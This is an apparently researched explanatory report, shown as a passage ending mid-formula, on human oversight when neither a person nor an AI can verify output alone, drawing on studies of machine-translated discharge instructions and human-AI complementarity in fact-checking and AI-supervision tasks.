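# Oversight when neither the human nor the AI can verify the work alone

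## What does it mean that neither the human nor the AI can check the work alone?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) usually means that a person reviews a system's output and approves, corrects or rejects it. This assumes that the person can tell good output from bad. Sometimes the person cannot, and the system makes too many mistakes for anyone to use its output unchecked. This problem occurs in translation, in medicine, and in the supervision of AI systems that know more about a subject than their supervisors do.

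Suppose a doctor in an American emergency department is discharging a patient who reads only Chinese, and the doctor reads no Chinese. The patient needs written instructions that give the diagnosis, the drugs to take and a number to call. The doctor types them in English, translates them with Google Translate, and then has to decide whether to give the patient the translation.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) put that choice to 65 doctors in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, using sentences from real discharge notes. One sentence gave the diagnosis as "epilepsy with breakthrough seizures" (seizures that occur despite treatment). It told the patient to resume two drugs and take a third, clonazepam, for one week as a "bridge" (a short course to cover the gap). A human translator's English version of the Chinese translation gives the diagnosis as "seizure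 of seizure" and the third drug as "Clonazepam-am-bridge". Bilingual doctors judged the translation inadequate and the risk life-threatening.

The doctor in this case knows what clonazepam is for, what may happen to a patient who skips it, and what the patient should be reading. The doctor is therefore the best judge of which mistakes would matter, but cannot tell whether the Chinese conveys the message. The translation system can translate between the two languages, though it makes mistakes, and its only input is the English text. A second output from the system, such as a translation back into English, may share the first one's faults because the same system produced both. Verifying an output means establishing, on grounds other than the producer's word, that it is correct enough for its use. Neither member of this human-AI pair (a person and an AI system that together produce or approve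 one output) can do that alone.

Withholding the translation has a downside too. Most patients who prefer another language still leave with instructions in English, according to *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, and clinicians who do translate them often turn informally to tools like Google Translate. Mehandru and colleagues told their doctors to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient. That makes withholding the sheet less risky, but it doesn't show whether the Chinese text is accurate. The dilemma also arises outside hospitals. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), people who spoke only English had to decide whether a Spanish version of official COVID-19 guidance was safe to pass to a neighbour.

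### Three easier situations

A doctor who reads Chinese well but has thirty patients waiting could check the sheet if given more time. More staff would solve this problem. Reading a random sample might too, since a competent reader can estimate from a few sheets how many of the rest are bad. Neither extra time nor sampling would help a doctor who reads no Chinese. The two problems are easy to confuse because clinicians often use machine translation when they are short of time, as *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (2022) notes alongside its interviews with 20 US clinicians.

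A system might instead be reliable enough to use unchecked, as a pocket calculator is. How reliable it must be depends on the use and the alternative. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's Azure AI Translator with professional translators on 148 passages from a Seattle children's hospital. In Spanish, 7% of both the machine's and the professionals' translations contained an error likely to affect care. A hospital that uses professional Spanish translations unchecked would therefore need some other reason to reject the machine's. The machine did worse than the professionals in Chinese, with such errors in 52% of passages against 20%, and in Somali, with 92% against 13%.

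Other results for Chinese are far better. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, found at least 90% of sentences accurate for both Google Translate and ChatGPT-4, with a potential for clinical harm of 6% or less. In *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), a conference abstract, professional interpreters scored 53 sets of instructions without knowing who or what had translated them. Google Translate and ChatGPT-4o were no worse than professionals in Chinese, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale. Martos and colleagues had allowed only 0.2 points, but the stricter margin does not explain the disagreement, because Azure's Chinese trailed by 0.89 points on fluency and 0.95 on meaning and would have failed the looser test too. The systems, source texts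 and graders all differed between the studies. Whether the doctor's case is still hard therefore depends on the system and the language, and newer models may have made Chinese easier.

A per-sentence accuracy rate can also mislead a doctor who must approve a whole sheet. If 90% of sentences are correct and errors are independent, a ten-sentence sheet has only about a 35% chance of being entirely correct (0.9 to the tenth power). Many of the errors would be harmless, but the doctor cannot tell which.

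The last easy case is when a third person who can check the work is available. *Evaluating human in the loop strategies* (2025) covers one such arrangement, in which people corrected ChatGPT-4o's translations of children's discharge instructions into six languages, including Chinese. The AI then serves as a drafting aid, and the quality of the translation depends mainly on the reviewer's skill. That skill has limits, as the 20% figure for professional Chinese translators suggests. Professional translation is also slow. Martos and colleagues put the wait at 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances and more commonly several days, by which time the patient has gone home.

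### Understanding, verifying and relying

A person can understand an output, verify it, or have good reason to rely on its source, and each of these is possible without the other two.

Martos and colleagues give an example of a translation error in a line about a "Yellow Zone" in a care plan. The English instruction was for a patient who felt unwell to take rescue medicines as well as the usual ones. The translation kept "I do not feel good" and left out the rest. A patient reading the translation understands every word but has no way to notice that the instruction is missing. Philosophers tend to think that understanding requires more than grasping the words. On many of the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), it requires grasping how the parts of something connect or what depends on what. Even in this fuller sense, feeling that you have understood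 something is a poor guide to whether you have. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

A mathematical result can be verified without understanding why it holds, as happened with the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which send each point of a space to another point by formulas built from sums and products of the coordinates. It held that such a map must have a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches space near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions that the AI system Claude Fable had helped to find. The mathematician Terence Tao set out the check in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The determinant is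 −2 everywhere, and the map sends three different points to the same place, so it can have no inverse. Anyone who can differentiate a polynomial can confirm this in a short calculation. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The existence of such a map looked like a miracle, in Tao's word, and the geometric explanation came afterwards. The check also didn't depend on the reputation of whoever supplied the map.

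Good reason to rely on a source is the subject of Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*. Suppose an eminent physicist tells a layman that a quark is a fundamental particle. The layman does not know what a quark is and could not test the statement, but can look into the physicist's credentials. Hardwig's formula for this is that B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe something. B's belief is then rational, Hardwig argued, and for B to insist on working the matter out alone would often be less so. (Hardwig also held that B's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself. Other philosophers find that notion of evidence too narrow, but the formula survives either way.)

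Most of what anyone believes rests on this sort of trust, and so does science. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. Hardwig required that a chain of trust end with someone who holds the necessary evidence. The physics collaboration met that requirement, because somebody had done each piece of the work and could answer questions about it. The chain for the doctor with the Chinese sheet does not, because it ends at the translation system and nobody along it has compared the Chinese with the English. The doctor can rely only on the system's record on similar texts, which shows how often it translates a sentence badly but not which sentences are bad.

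Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without holding the evidence for it, or the knower in such cases is the group. The second option suggests a way to think about a human-AI pair, since the doctor's knowledge of medicine and the system's knowledge of Chinese might together allow a check that neither could do alone. In the physics group, each necessary piece of knowledge was held by some member, but nothing guarantees that for the pair.

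### Oversight and reliance

AI researchers face the same difficulty with systems that outdo the people training them. Scalable oversight is the usual name for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks people cannot judge unaided. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean getting through a large number of outputs, which can be a problem even for someone able to judge each one.

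Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Suppose the English says 100 mg and the Chinese line shows 1000 mg. The doctor can read the numerals, so approving the sheet anyway would be automation bias. Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. It can happen without automation bias, since the doctor may have carefully checked a page that showed no sign of the error.

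Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Mehandru and colleagues tested 28 sentences, deliberately weighted towards difficult ones, and bilingual doctors judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate. No blanket policy would have achieved appropriate reliance, since a doctor who approved every translation would have been wrong 13 times and one who refused every translation would have been wrong 15 times. Jain and colleagues also cite a looser definition from Lee and See, on which reliance is appropriate when trust matches the system's real capability. A doctor could meet that standard by trusting Google Translate exactly as much as its record warrants, and still hand over the epilepsy sentence.

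### Four senses of "responsible"

If the patient comes to harm, people will ask who was responsible, and the word has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the passengers' safety because that was the captain's job, and responsible for the loss of the ship because the captain's drinking caused it. The captain blamed the winter storms. A storm can be responsible for a wreck in the sense of causing it, but only the captain could face a court, or moral blame, for the deaths. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to AI systems. For the doctor's case, it helps to separate having caused something, having a duty, owing an explanation, and being open to blame or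 legal liability.

Causing an outcome is the least demanding. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The software's output, the doctor's decision to hand over the sheet and the hospital's lack of a translator that evening could all be causes.

A duty comes with a role, and on Porter and colleagues' account moral and legal duties fall on people and institutions, while a translation system has only tasks. They add that a person should be able to fulfill a duty with the abilities and support they have, and give the counterexample of a driver who is expected to take over instantly from a self-driving car. By that standard, the doctor should not have a duty to guarantee that the Chinese text is accurate, but could reasonably have a duty to look for an interpreter or to warn the patient that a machine did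 the translating.

The person who owes an explanation is often also the person to blame. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) describes the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI as treating answerability as a part of moral responsibility. But someone can owe an explanation without being to blame, because the explanation may be a good one. The doctor may owe the patient's family an account of why the sheet went out, and may be able to say that no interpreter was free, the patient was leaving, and the hospital had approved the tool.

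Blame and liability have the strictest conditions. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can bear neither, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act differently. Moral blame also requires that a person knew, or should have known, enough about the act (the epistemic condition). A doctor who could not have spotted the error may not meet this condition. If nobody else meets the conditions for blame either, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

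Whether the human and the AI can detect an error together is a separate question from who is responsible if they miss it. A court might order a hospital to pay for a mistranslation that no doctor or software could have caught. A doctor who hands over a sheet without looking at the doses has been careless even if everything on it is correct.

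## Can two unreliable judges be more reliable together?

A doctor who reads no Chinese and a translation system that makes mistakes might still produce a better sheet together than either would alone. Researchers call it complementarity when a pair is more accurate than its better member. The comparison is with the better member because a hospital that knew which one was better could use it alone.

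One way to make the pair more reliable is to have the human and the AI each give an answer and use a rule to choose between them case by case. The rule might select a program's reading of one scan and a radiologist's reading of the next. The pair can also turn the output into a form the human can judge. The doctor cannot read the Chinese sheet but can read a translation of it back into English (backtranslation), or compare the numerals in the two versions. Or the pair can split the task so that each member does the part it knows. The doctor might replace the clinical shorthand "bridge" with plain words before translation, and mark the sentences in which a mistake would be dangerous.

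Choosing between two first answers cannot help when both are wrong. Estimates of a quantity are a partial exception, because the average of two wrong numbers can be closer to the truth than either. Putting the question in a new form or splitting the task can help even when both answers are wrong. A doctor who sees "seizure of seizure" in an English translation can reword the original sentence and translate it again, and the new translation may be right. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, make the general point that a pair whose members exchange information can reach an answer that neither first proposed.

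Selection also needs two answers to choose from, and the doctor has no Chinese version to compare with the machine's. But the doctor can give a verdict on whether the sheet is safe to hand over, and so can a program. Many of the experiments on human-AI pairs study such verdicts.

### The limit on selection

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) derives the maximum gain from selection and measures it on tasks that resemble AI supervision, such as spotting a deceptive reply or an unsafe plan for a robot. Let H be 1 when the human's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let A be the same for the AI. Each question then falls into one of four groups. The shares below come from 3,957 questions, with Anthropic's Sonnet as the AI and the vote of three people working without help as the human answer.

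| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| Human wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The opportunity, Pr(H=1, A=0), is the share of questions on which the human's answer would correct the AI's. The risk, Pr(H=0, A=1), is the share on which the human's answer would replace a correct AI answer with a wrong one.

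A perfect selector fails only when both members are wrong, so its accuracy is the sum of the other three groups, 49.8 + 12.7 + 15.5 = 78.0%. It beats the AI by 12.7 points, the share of questions that only the human gets right (the opportunity), and beats the human by 15.5 points, the share that only the AI gets right (the risk). Its gain over the better member is therefore min{opportunity, risk}, or 12.7 points. No selector can answer the remaining 22.0%, about 870 questions, correctly.

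A real selector does worse. If it starts with the AI's answers and switches to the human's on some questions, each switch in the opportunity group adds a correct answer, each switch in the risk group removes one, and other switches don't affect the score. Choosing at random whenever exactly one member is right would score 63.9%, less than the AI alone. To beat the AI, a selector has to pick the right member on more than 55% of those questions.

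The two accuracy figures do not settle how large the opportunity is. With the same 62.5% and 65.3%, the human might be right only on questions the AI also gets right, and a perfect selector would gain nothing. Or the two might never fail on the same question, and a perfect selector would score 100%. Shi and colleagues measure the overlap by comparing how often both are wrong with how often that would happen if their errors were independent:

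excess joint error = Pr(H=0, A=0) − Pr(H=0) × Pr(A=0)

If their errors were independent, both judges would be wrong on 0.375 × 0.347, or 13.0%, of questions. They are actually both wrong on 22.0%, which is 9.0 points more. Each extra point lowers both the opportunity and the risk by one point, and so lowers the most that selection can gain by one point. With independent errors, the opportunity would have been 21.7% and a perfect selector would have scored 87.0%.

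Some overlap in errors is expected because some questions are hard for everyone, but people's errors overlap less with an AI's than two AIs' errors do with each other. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, on a scale where 1 means the two always fail together, while the correlation between Sonnet and Google's Gemini was 0.60. Perfect selection between the two models would have scored 74.9%, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for a model paired with people. So a panel of ordinary people was a better partner for an AI than a second AI of similar accuracy. But a doctor at a discharge desk has no panel, and single judges do worse than panels in studies that report both.

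### Knowing which judge to believe

Following the more confident member is not a safe way to choose between verdicts, even if the probabilities each member gives with its verdicts are calibrated. Calibrated means that of all the cases given 80%, 80% turn out as predicted.

Suppose a doctor and a program each estimate the chance that a discharge sheet contains a dangerous error, for nine sheets. On four sheets both say 80%, and all four are dangerous. On three sheets both say 25%, and one of them is dangerous. On one sheet the doctor says 80% and the program says 25%, and on the last the doctor says 25% and the program says 80%. Neither of these two sheets is dangerous. The doctor is calibrated, because four of the five sheets the doctor rated at 80% are dangerous, as is one of the four rated at 25%. The program is calibrated too, with the same totals. If any estimate above 50% counts as a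 verdict of "dangerous", each is right on seven of the nine sheets.

Following the more confident member means rejecting both disputed sheets, because 80% is further from even odds than 25%. This scores six, which is worse than either member alone. Averaging the probabilities gives 52.5% for the disputed sheets and the same score. Treating every disputed sheet as fine would score eight, but neither member's own figures show that this is the rule to use. Finding that rule takes a record of how their past disagreements turned out.

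Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that the problem is general for yes-or-no questions. If a fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into a verdict is never less accurate than the worse member, in any possible situation, it must in effect always follow the same member. This is because a calibrated 80% is an average over all the cases in which the doctor says 80%, and the cases in which the program disagrees may be quite unlike the rest.

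The theorem leaves an exception for a calibrated member who is completely certain. That member is always right, so the other can safely defer. This suggests letting one member decide and the other override only obvious mistakes, such as a mismatched dose. This arrangement would not have caught the garbled clonazepam instruction, because a doctor who knew no Chinese could not be certain of anything about it.

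Peng and colleagues point out that methods with guarantees make further assumptions. One is independence. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows that a majority is more accurate than a single juror if jurors vote independently and each is right more often than not. Nobody can guarantee independence between a human and an AI, and two voters who disagree have no majority anyway. The other assumption is that the judges' joint behaviour is known from data on what each one said and what turned out to be true. These are conditions for a guarantee, so they leave open how often a simple confidence rule works in practice.

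### A gain that did not carry over

Jain and colleagues found a confidence rule that worked. They took 1,918 factual sentences from Gemini's replies to users and asked people and an AI whether each was accurate. For each sentence, the AI ran the same process 50 times: it searched the web, selected quotations and reasoned to a verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the most common verdict. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences. The people, who could also search online, were right on 75.1% individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

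The rule accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise took the people's vote. That sent 280 sentences to the people, who were right on 71.3% of them, against 60.5% for the AI. These were 15% of all the sentences, so the 10.8-point advantage raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The researchers chose 0.62 because it did about best on these same sentences, which tends to inflate a result. But a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, and 0.62 gave 90.3% when the researchers collected new ratings from a more practised pool of people.

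Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried confidence rules on a wider mix of tasks, including fact questions, long reading passages, graduate-level science and deception detection. On 952 test questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and a majority vote among people scored 49.9%. The best rule scored 69.3%, about four questions more than the AI alone. The researchers estimated that they had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the study cannot show whether the gain was real.

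There was also less to gain, because people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The AI was 19 points more accurate overall, so it must have been right where people were wrong on about 28%. When only one of them was right, it was therefore the AI about three times out of four. A selector needs very good information to justify choosing the human's answer over the AI's under those conditions.

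Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing, with an opportunity of 12.7%. For each combination, they used the selection rule that did best on the test questions, which they could identify only in hindsight. Even so, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better member. A large gap in accuracy cannot explain this, because the people and AI were almost equally accurate.

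The problem was that confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. One measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Stated confidence reached 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, and agreement among the human raters reached 0.64. Xu and colleagues found about 0.5 on their deception tasks, so the AI was about as confident when it missed a deception as when it caught one. Recalibrating the probabilities makes them match actual accuracy more closely on average, but it does not necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

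Even a score that does separate them may not be enough, because choosing between the human and the AI requires knowing where the human is better, not just where the AI is weak. In the fact-checking study, the AI's accuracy fell by 27 points on the low-confidence sentences, while people's fell by only 9. But the 122 low-confidence test questions that Xu and colleagues examined were hard for both. The majority answer among people scored 35.2% and the AI scored 37.7%.

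Fact-checking probably suits selection because people can look things up online, and what they find does not depend on the AI's reasoning. The study by Xu and colleagues offers some support for this. It included 180 fact questions that call for web searches, and on those the combined score was 88.3%, against 86.7% for the AI. Jain and colleagues found the same 1.6-point gain, though here it amounts to three questions. The two later studies were also stricter, since they fitted their rules on one set of questions and tested them on another. There is little reason so far to expect the positive result on tasks other than fact-checking.

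Shi and colleagues also tried choosing between the person and the AI by the content of the question. They wrote instructions based on the earlier study's findings, such as sending web lookups and cases of emotional manipulation to people and technical audits to the AI, and had a language model apply them. Across the eight datasets, this scored about one point below the AI alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The patterns from the earlier study's tasks had not carried over to these. A hospital that wanted to know when to believe its doctors over its software would therefore probably need to have bilingual reviewers grade the sheets that both had judged, and keep a separate record for each language.

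### Giving the human something to judge

Selection leaves each member's answer unchanged, whereas assistance is meant to improve the human's answer. Whether it does depends on what the human is shown.

Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help on the sentences their AI was unsure about. Only showing people the search results and the quotations the AI had selected, without its reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy. This evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's undisclosed verdict was right, but made no significant difference when the verdict was wrong (61.5% to 64.0%). Displays that combined the verdict with the AI's reasoning or confidence made people more likely to be wrong when the AI was. In a larger follow-up, the majority vote of people shown the evidence was 84.5% accurate on the 280 sentences, and the combined accuracy over the full set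 rose from 89.3% to 91.3%.

The evidence puts the AI's output into a form that people can judge. A rater who has never heard of a minor politician cannot assess the verdict "accurate", but can see whether a quotation supports the sentence. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, however, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer made a significant difference, perhaps because raters had learned to find it themselves. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, now lowered their accuracy.

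Offering several answers instead of one worked less well. Shi and colleagues showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. People's overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because a 7.3-point rise on the questions Sonnet got right largely offset a fall from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions it got wrong. The opportunity, which is the AI's error rate times people's accuracy on those errors, fell from 12.7% (0.347 × 0.367) to about 7.1% (0.347 × 0.206). A perfect selector would therefore score about 72.5%, down from 78.0% with unaided people.

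When Sonnet's favourite was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a lie-detection dataset and 16% on one about emotional conversations. They did not know which candidate the AI preferred. A list gives a rater more of the AI's opinions but no independent way to test them. Xu and colleagues saw something similar with two candidates. Individual accuracy on low-confidence questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%, but mostly because people adopted correct suggestions. Shi and colleagues did not record random assignment of people to the assisted and unaided groups, so some of the drop they report may reflect who took part.

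### Splitting the work

Xu and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini break each question into smaller ones, about nine on average. The model answered the ones it was confident about, passed about a fifth of all the smaller questions to a person, and combined the answers into a final one. This method was more accurate than people answering whole questions unaided on 20 fact-search questions (55% versus 45%) and on 16 questions about long texts (62.5% versus 37.5%). It was less accurate on 12 graduate-level science questions (8% versus 50%), and it got all 17 questions about deception wrong.

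The failures on deception occurred because the model divided each conversation by subject matter. Given a chat about gardening, it wrote questions about gardening and none about whether the assistant was deceiving the user, so people never got to use the one ability the task needed from them. These are small samples, but the mistake is easy to recognise. Whoever divides the task has to know which part the other member is good at.

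Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the overall objective in view while Gemini divided the task into smaller questions. Accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% in cases where Gemini was wrong. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, the system had already filled in answers to 96% of the smaller questions, so there was little division of labour and people mostly reviewed its work.

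In the doctor's case, it is obvious who knows which part, but comparing the Chinese with the English requires knowing both medicine and Chinese. Splitting the work can make errors less likely by giving the system clearer sentences to translate, but by itself it doesn't assign anyone to make that comparison.

### What hundreds of experiments show on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. Human-AI pairs did better than humans alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

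Where people outperformed the AI, pairs beat both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46, but where the AI outperformed people, pairs fell short of it by 0.54. An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, described in the review, shows both outcomes with an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. The human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems reviewed, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

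Later reviews qualify the overall picture but don't overturn it. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, notes that the loss disappears when the 2024 analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a larger analysis of newer systems, found the loss again. It used AI agents to search for experiments with generative AI and extract their results, and gathered 420 papers. Pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better member by 0.35, or by 0.20 after outlying experiments were removed. Only 54 of the experiments had measured the AI alone, which is necessary for the comparison with the better member.

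Experiments that divided the labour between people and AI tended to show better results in the 2026 analysis. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance, with an average gain of 0.22 and an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. Neither finding is strong. The 2026 result comes from exploratory comparisons that were not corrected for multiple testing, and the experiments that divided labour may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

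Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the average is too pessimistic because most experiments give people no chance to learn. Among the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis, they found only ten in which participants were told the correct answer after each case. With such feedback, pairs did slightly better than their stronger member (0.12), and without it slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). No experiment varied only feedback, so something else may explain the difference.

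The idea fits the theorem about confidence, because feedback is how a person builds a record of when the AI is right and they are wrong. But it doesn't help the doctor much, because the patient goes home with the sheet and the doctor may never learn whether the Chinese was correct.

These averages also leave out the most favourable cases for division of labour. The 2024 analysis required separate scores for the human alone and the AI alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge excludes tasks that one cannot do without the other. A doctor who writes no Chinese, for example, has no meaningful score for producing the sheet alone. The pair obviously does better than the doctor at that task, but it remains unclear how many of the pair's sheets are safe.

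### What complementarity can justify

Suppose a hospital found that doctors using a translation tool approved safer sheets than either the doctors or the tool could manage alone. Ferrario and colleagues argue that this would give a patient some reason to trust their sheet, but much less than calling this complementarity a gold standard would suggest.

Researchers establish complementarity after the decisions have been made, using reference answers, which are the answers a study treats as correct. These usually come from experts the pair cannot consult. They are not available when the pair has to decide, and the pair would not be needed if they were. The doctor therefore cannot use a finding of complementarity to decide whether to trust the software or their own doubts about the sheet at hand.

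Complementarity is also a relative standard, so a pair can meet it and still do badly. On the 122 low-confidence questions in the study by Xu and colleagues, the best selection rule scored only 41.8%, yet it beat both the people and the AI. Conversely, a doctor who always deferred to an AI that made no mistakes would be perfectly reliable, but without complementarity, because the pair could not beat the AI. A pair can also do better overall but worse for some group of patients, such as the speakers of one language.

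Ferrario and colleagues treat past complementarity only as evidence that the human and the AI are reliable as a pair. They start from reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. They treat the pair, working to a fixed procedure, as such a process. A patient or a regulator is justified in accepting its output if the procedure is reliable for that task. Other evidence of reliability includes tests under real conditions of use, training for the people involved, and monitoring after the software changes.

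This is a weaker requirement than Hardwig's. He wanted the chain of trust to end with someone who holds the evidence, whereas a reliabilist can accept a sheet that nobody has compared with the original, provided the procedure usually gets similar sheets right. The difficulty is deciding which sheets count as similar. A good record on routine instructions about fever and fluids may be weak evidence that the procedure will get an unusual course of clonazepam right, and the patient has no way to know which record applies. Records also go out of date. In the fact-checking study, the help that had worked stopped working as the raters improved.

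Ferrario and colleagues add that a gain means little unless we know how large it is and how much effort it took. The fact-checking study allows a rough estimate of both. Its unaided raters gave about 5.5 ratings per sentence, or some 1,500 ratings for the 280 sentences the rule sent to them. This produced about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI would have given. At the study's average of 25 ratings an hour, each additional correct verdict took about two hours of human work.

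## Can people find mistakes in a translation they cannot read?

The number of mistakes a doctor has to find depends on the language, the translation system and the length of the text. In the Seattle comparison, Martos and colleagues counted the passages with an error that graders expected to delay care, impair it or harm the patient. For Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, the share ranged from 7% in Spanish to 92% in Somali, and was 41% in Vietnamese. In one translation, an instruction for parents to check the position of a nasogastric tube (a feeding tube passed through the nose) before each feed referred to a "test tube" instead. In another, the changes in sensation that patients should expect after surgery became "changes in poetry".

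Each passage was only 30 to 80 words long, but a patient takes home the whole sheet. Azure made at least one such error in 24% of the 34 sheets in Spanish, 82% in Vietnamese, 88% in Chinese and 97% in Somali. Professional translators did so in 12% of sheets in Spanish, 38% in Vietnamese, 59% in Chinese and 32% in Somali.

The hospital had chosen Azure, which Microsoft built only for translation, over a large language model (LLM), a general text generator like the one behind ChatGPT. It did so partly for fear that an LLM would invent content. Two emergency-department studies from 2026 tested LLMs and found few serious errors. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, doctors and interpreters reviewed 100 sets of instructions translated into Spanish by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. One reviewer objected to one translation's use of *conmoción cerebral*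 for "concussion", which the researchers later accepted as a regional variant.

In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) translated four discharge sheets into three less common languages (Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese) with the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. Hospital translators saw potential harm in three of the twelve translations from Copilot, three of the twelve from Google Translate and none of the twelve from ChatGPT-4. Twelve translations are too few to show that ChatGPT-4 was safe, because a system that made a harmful error in one out of ten would still produce twelve without any 28% of the time.

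Russian was harder than Chinese in the study by Kong and colleagues. According to the review *Beyond translation* (2026), about 89% of ChatGPT-4's Russian sentences were accurate, compared with about 80% of Google Translate's. Newer models probably do better than these, but the doctor still has to work out which sentences are wrong.

### How the checks work

Quality estimation means scoring a translation automatically, without a correct translation to compare it with. Developers train a program on translations that people have already graded, to predict the grade from the original and the translation. Mehandru and colleagues used a program called COMET-QE, which gives each translation a score from −1 to 1. A doctor would not know how to interpret a score of 0.09, so the researchers turned the scores into three labels. They chose the cut-offs with the help of a bilingual doctor, who judged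 125 sentences from simulated medical conversations. They labeled translations that scored above 0.101 as consistent with the original, those between 0.072 and 0.101 as having most of the meaning, and those below 0.072 as missing significant parts.

The labels were informative, but some were too favorable. Bilingual doctors judged that four of the 14 translations with the top label were inadequate. Nine of the 28 translations in the experiment posed a moderate or greater risk to the patient, including two with the top label.

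Error highlights are more specific. A program marks possible errors in the translation and colours them by severity. This is useful to a translator, but a person who reads only English won't know what a coloured Spanish word means or what it should have been. An LLM can instead write a short assessment in English, which the user can read but can't check for accuracy. *Should I Share this Translation?* tested both highlights and written explanations, with Meta's Llama 3 prompted to write explanations of fewer than three sentences.

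Backtranslation lets the user compare the original English text with the English translated back from the Chinese. It takes only one more click, and many people who use translation software already do it.

A question-and-answer table breaks the comparison into smaller parts. *ASKQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) introduces a method for doing this. An LLM first lists the separate facts in the English sentence, and a second program removes any that the sentence does not support. An LLM then writes questions about the remaining facts and answers each one twice, once from the original English and once from the backtranslation. Different answers suggest a translation error.

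Suppose the backtranslation of the epilepsy sentence matched the human translator's English version. The answer to "What is the diagnosis?" would be "epilepsy with breakthrough seizures" in the original and "seizure of seizure" in the backtranslation. The answer to "How long should the patient take clonazepam?" would be one week in both. A doctor comparing these answers could see at once which part had gone wrong.

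The method can also produce a single score, which is the average similarity of the paired answers:

score = (1/N) × Σ D(answer from the original, answer from the backtranslation)

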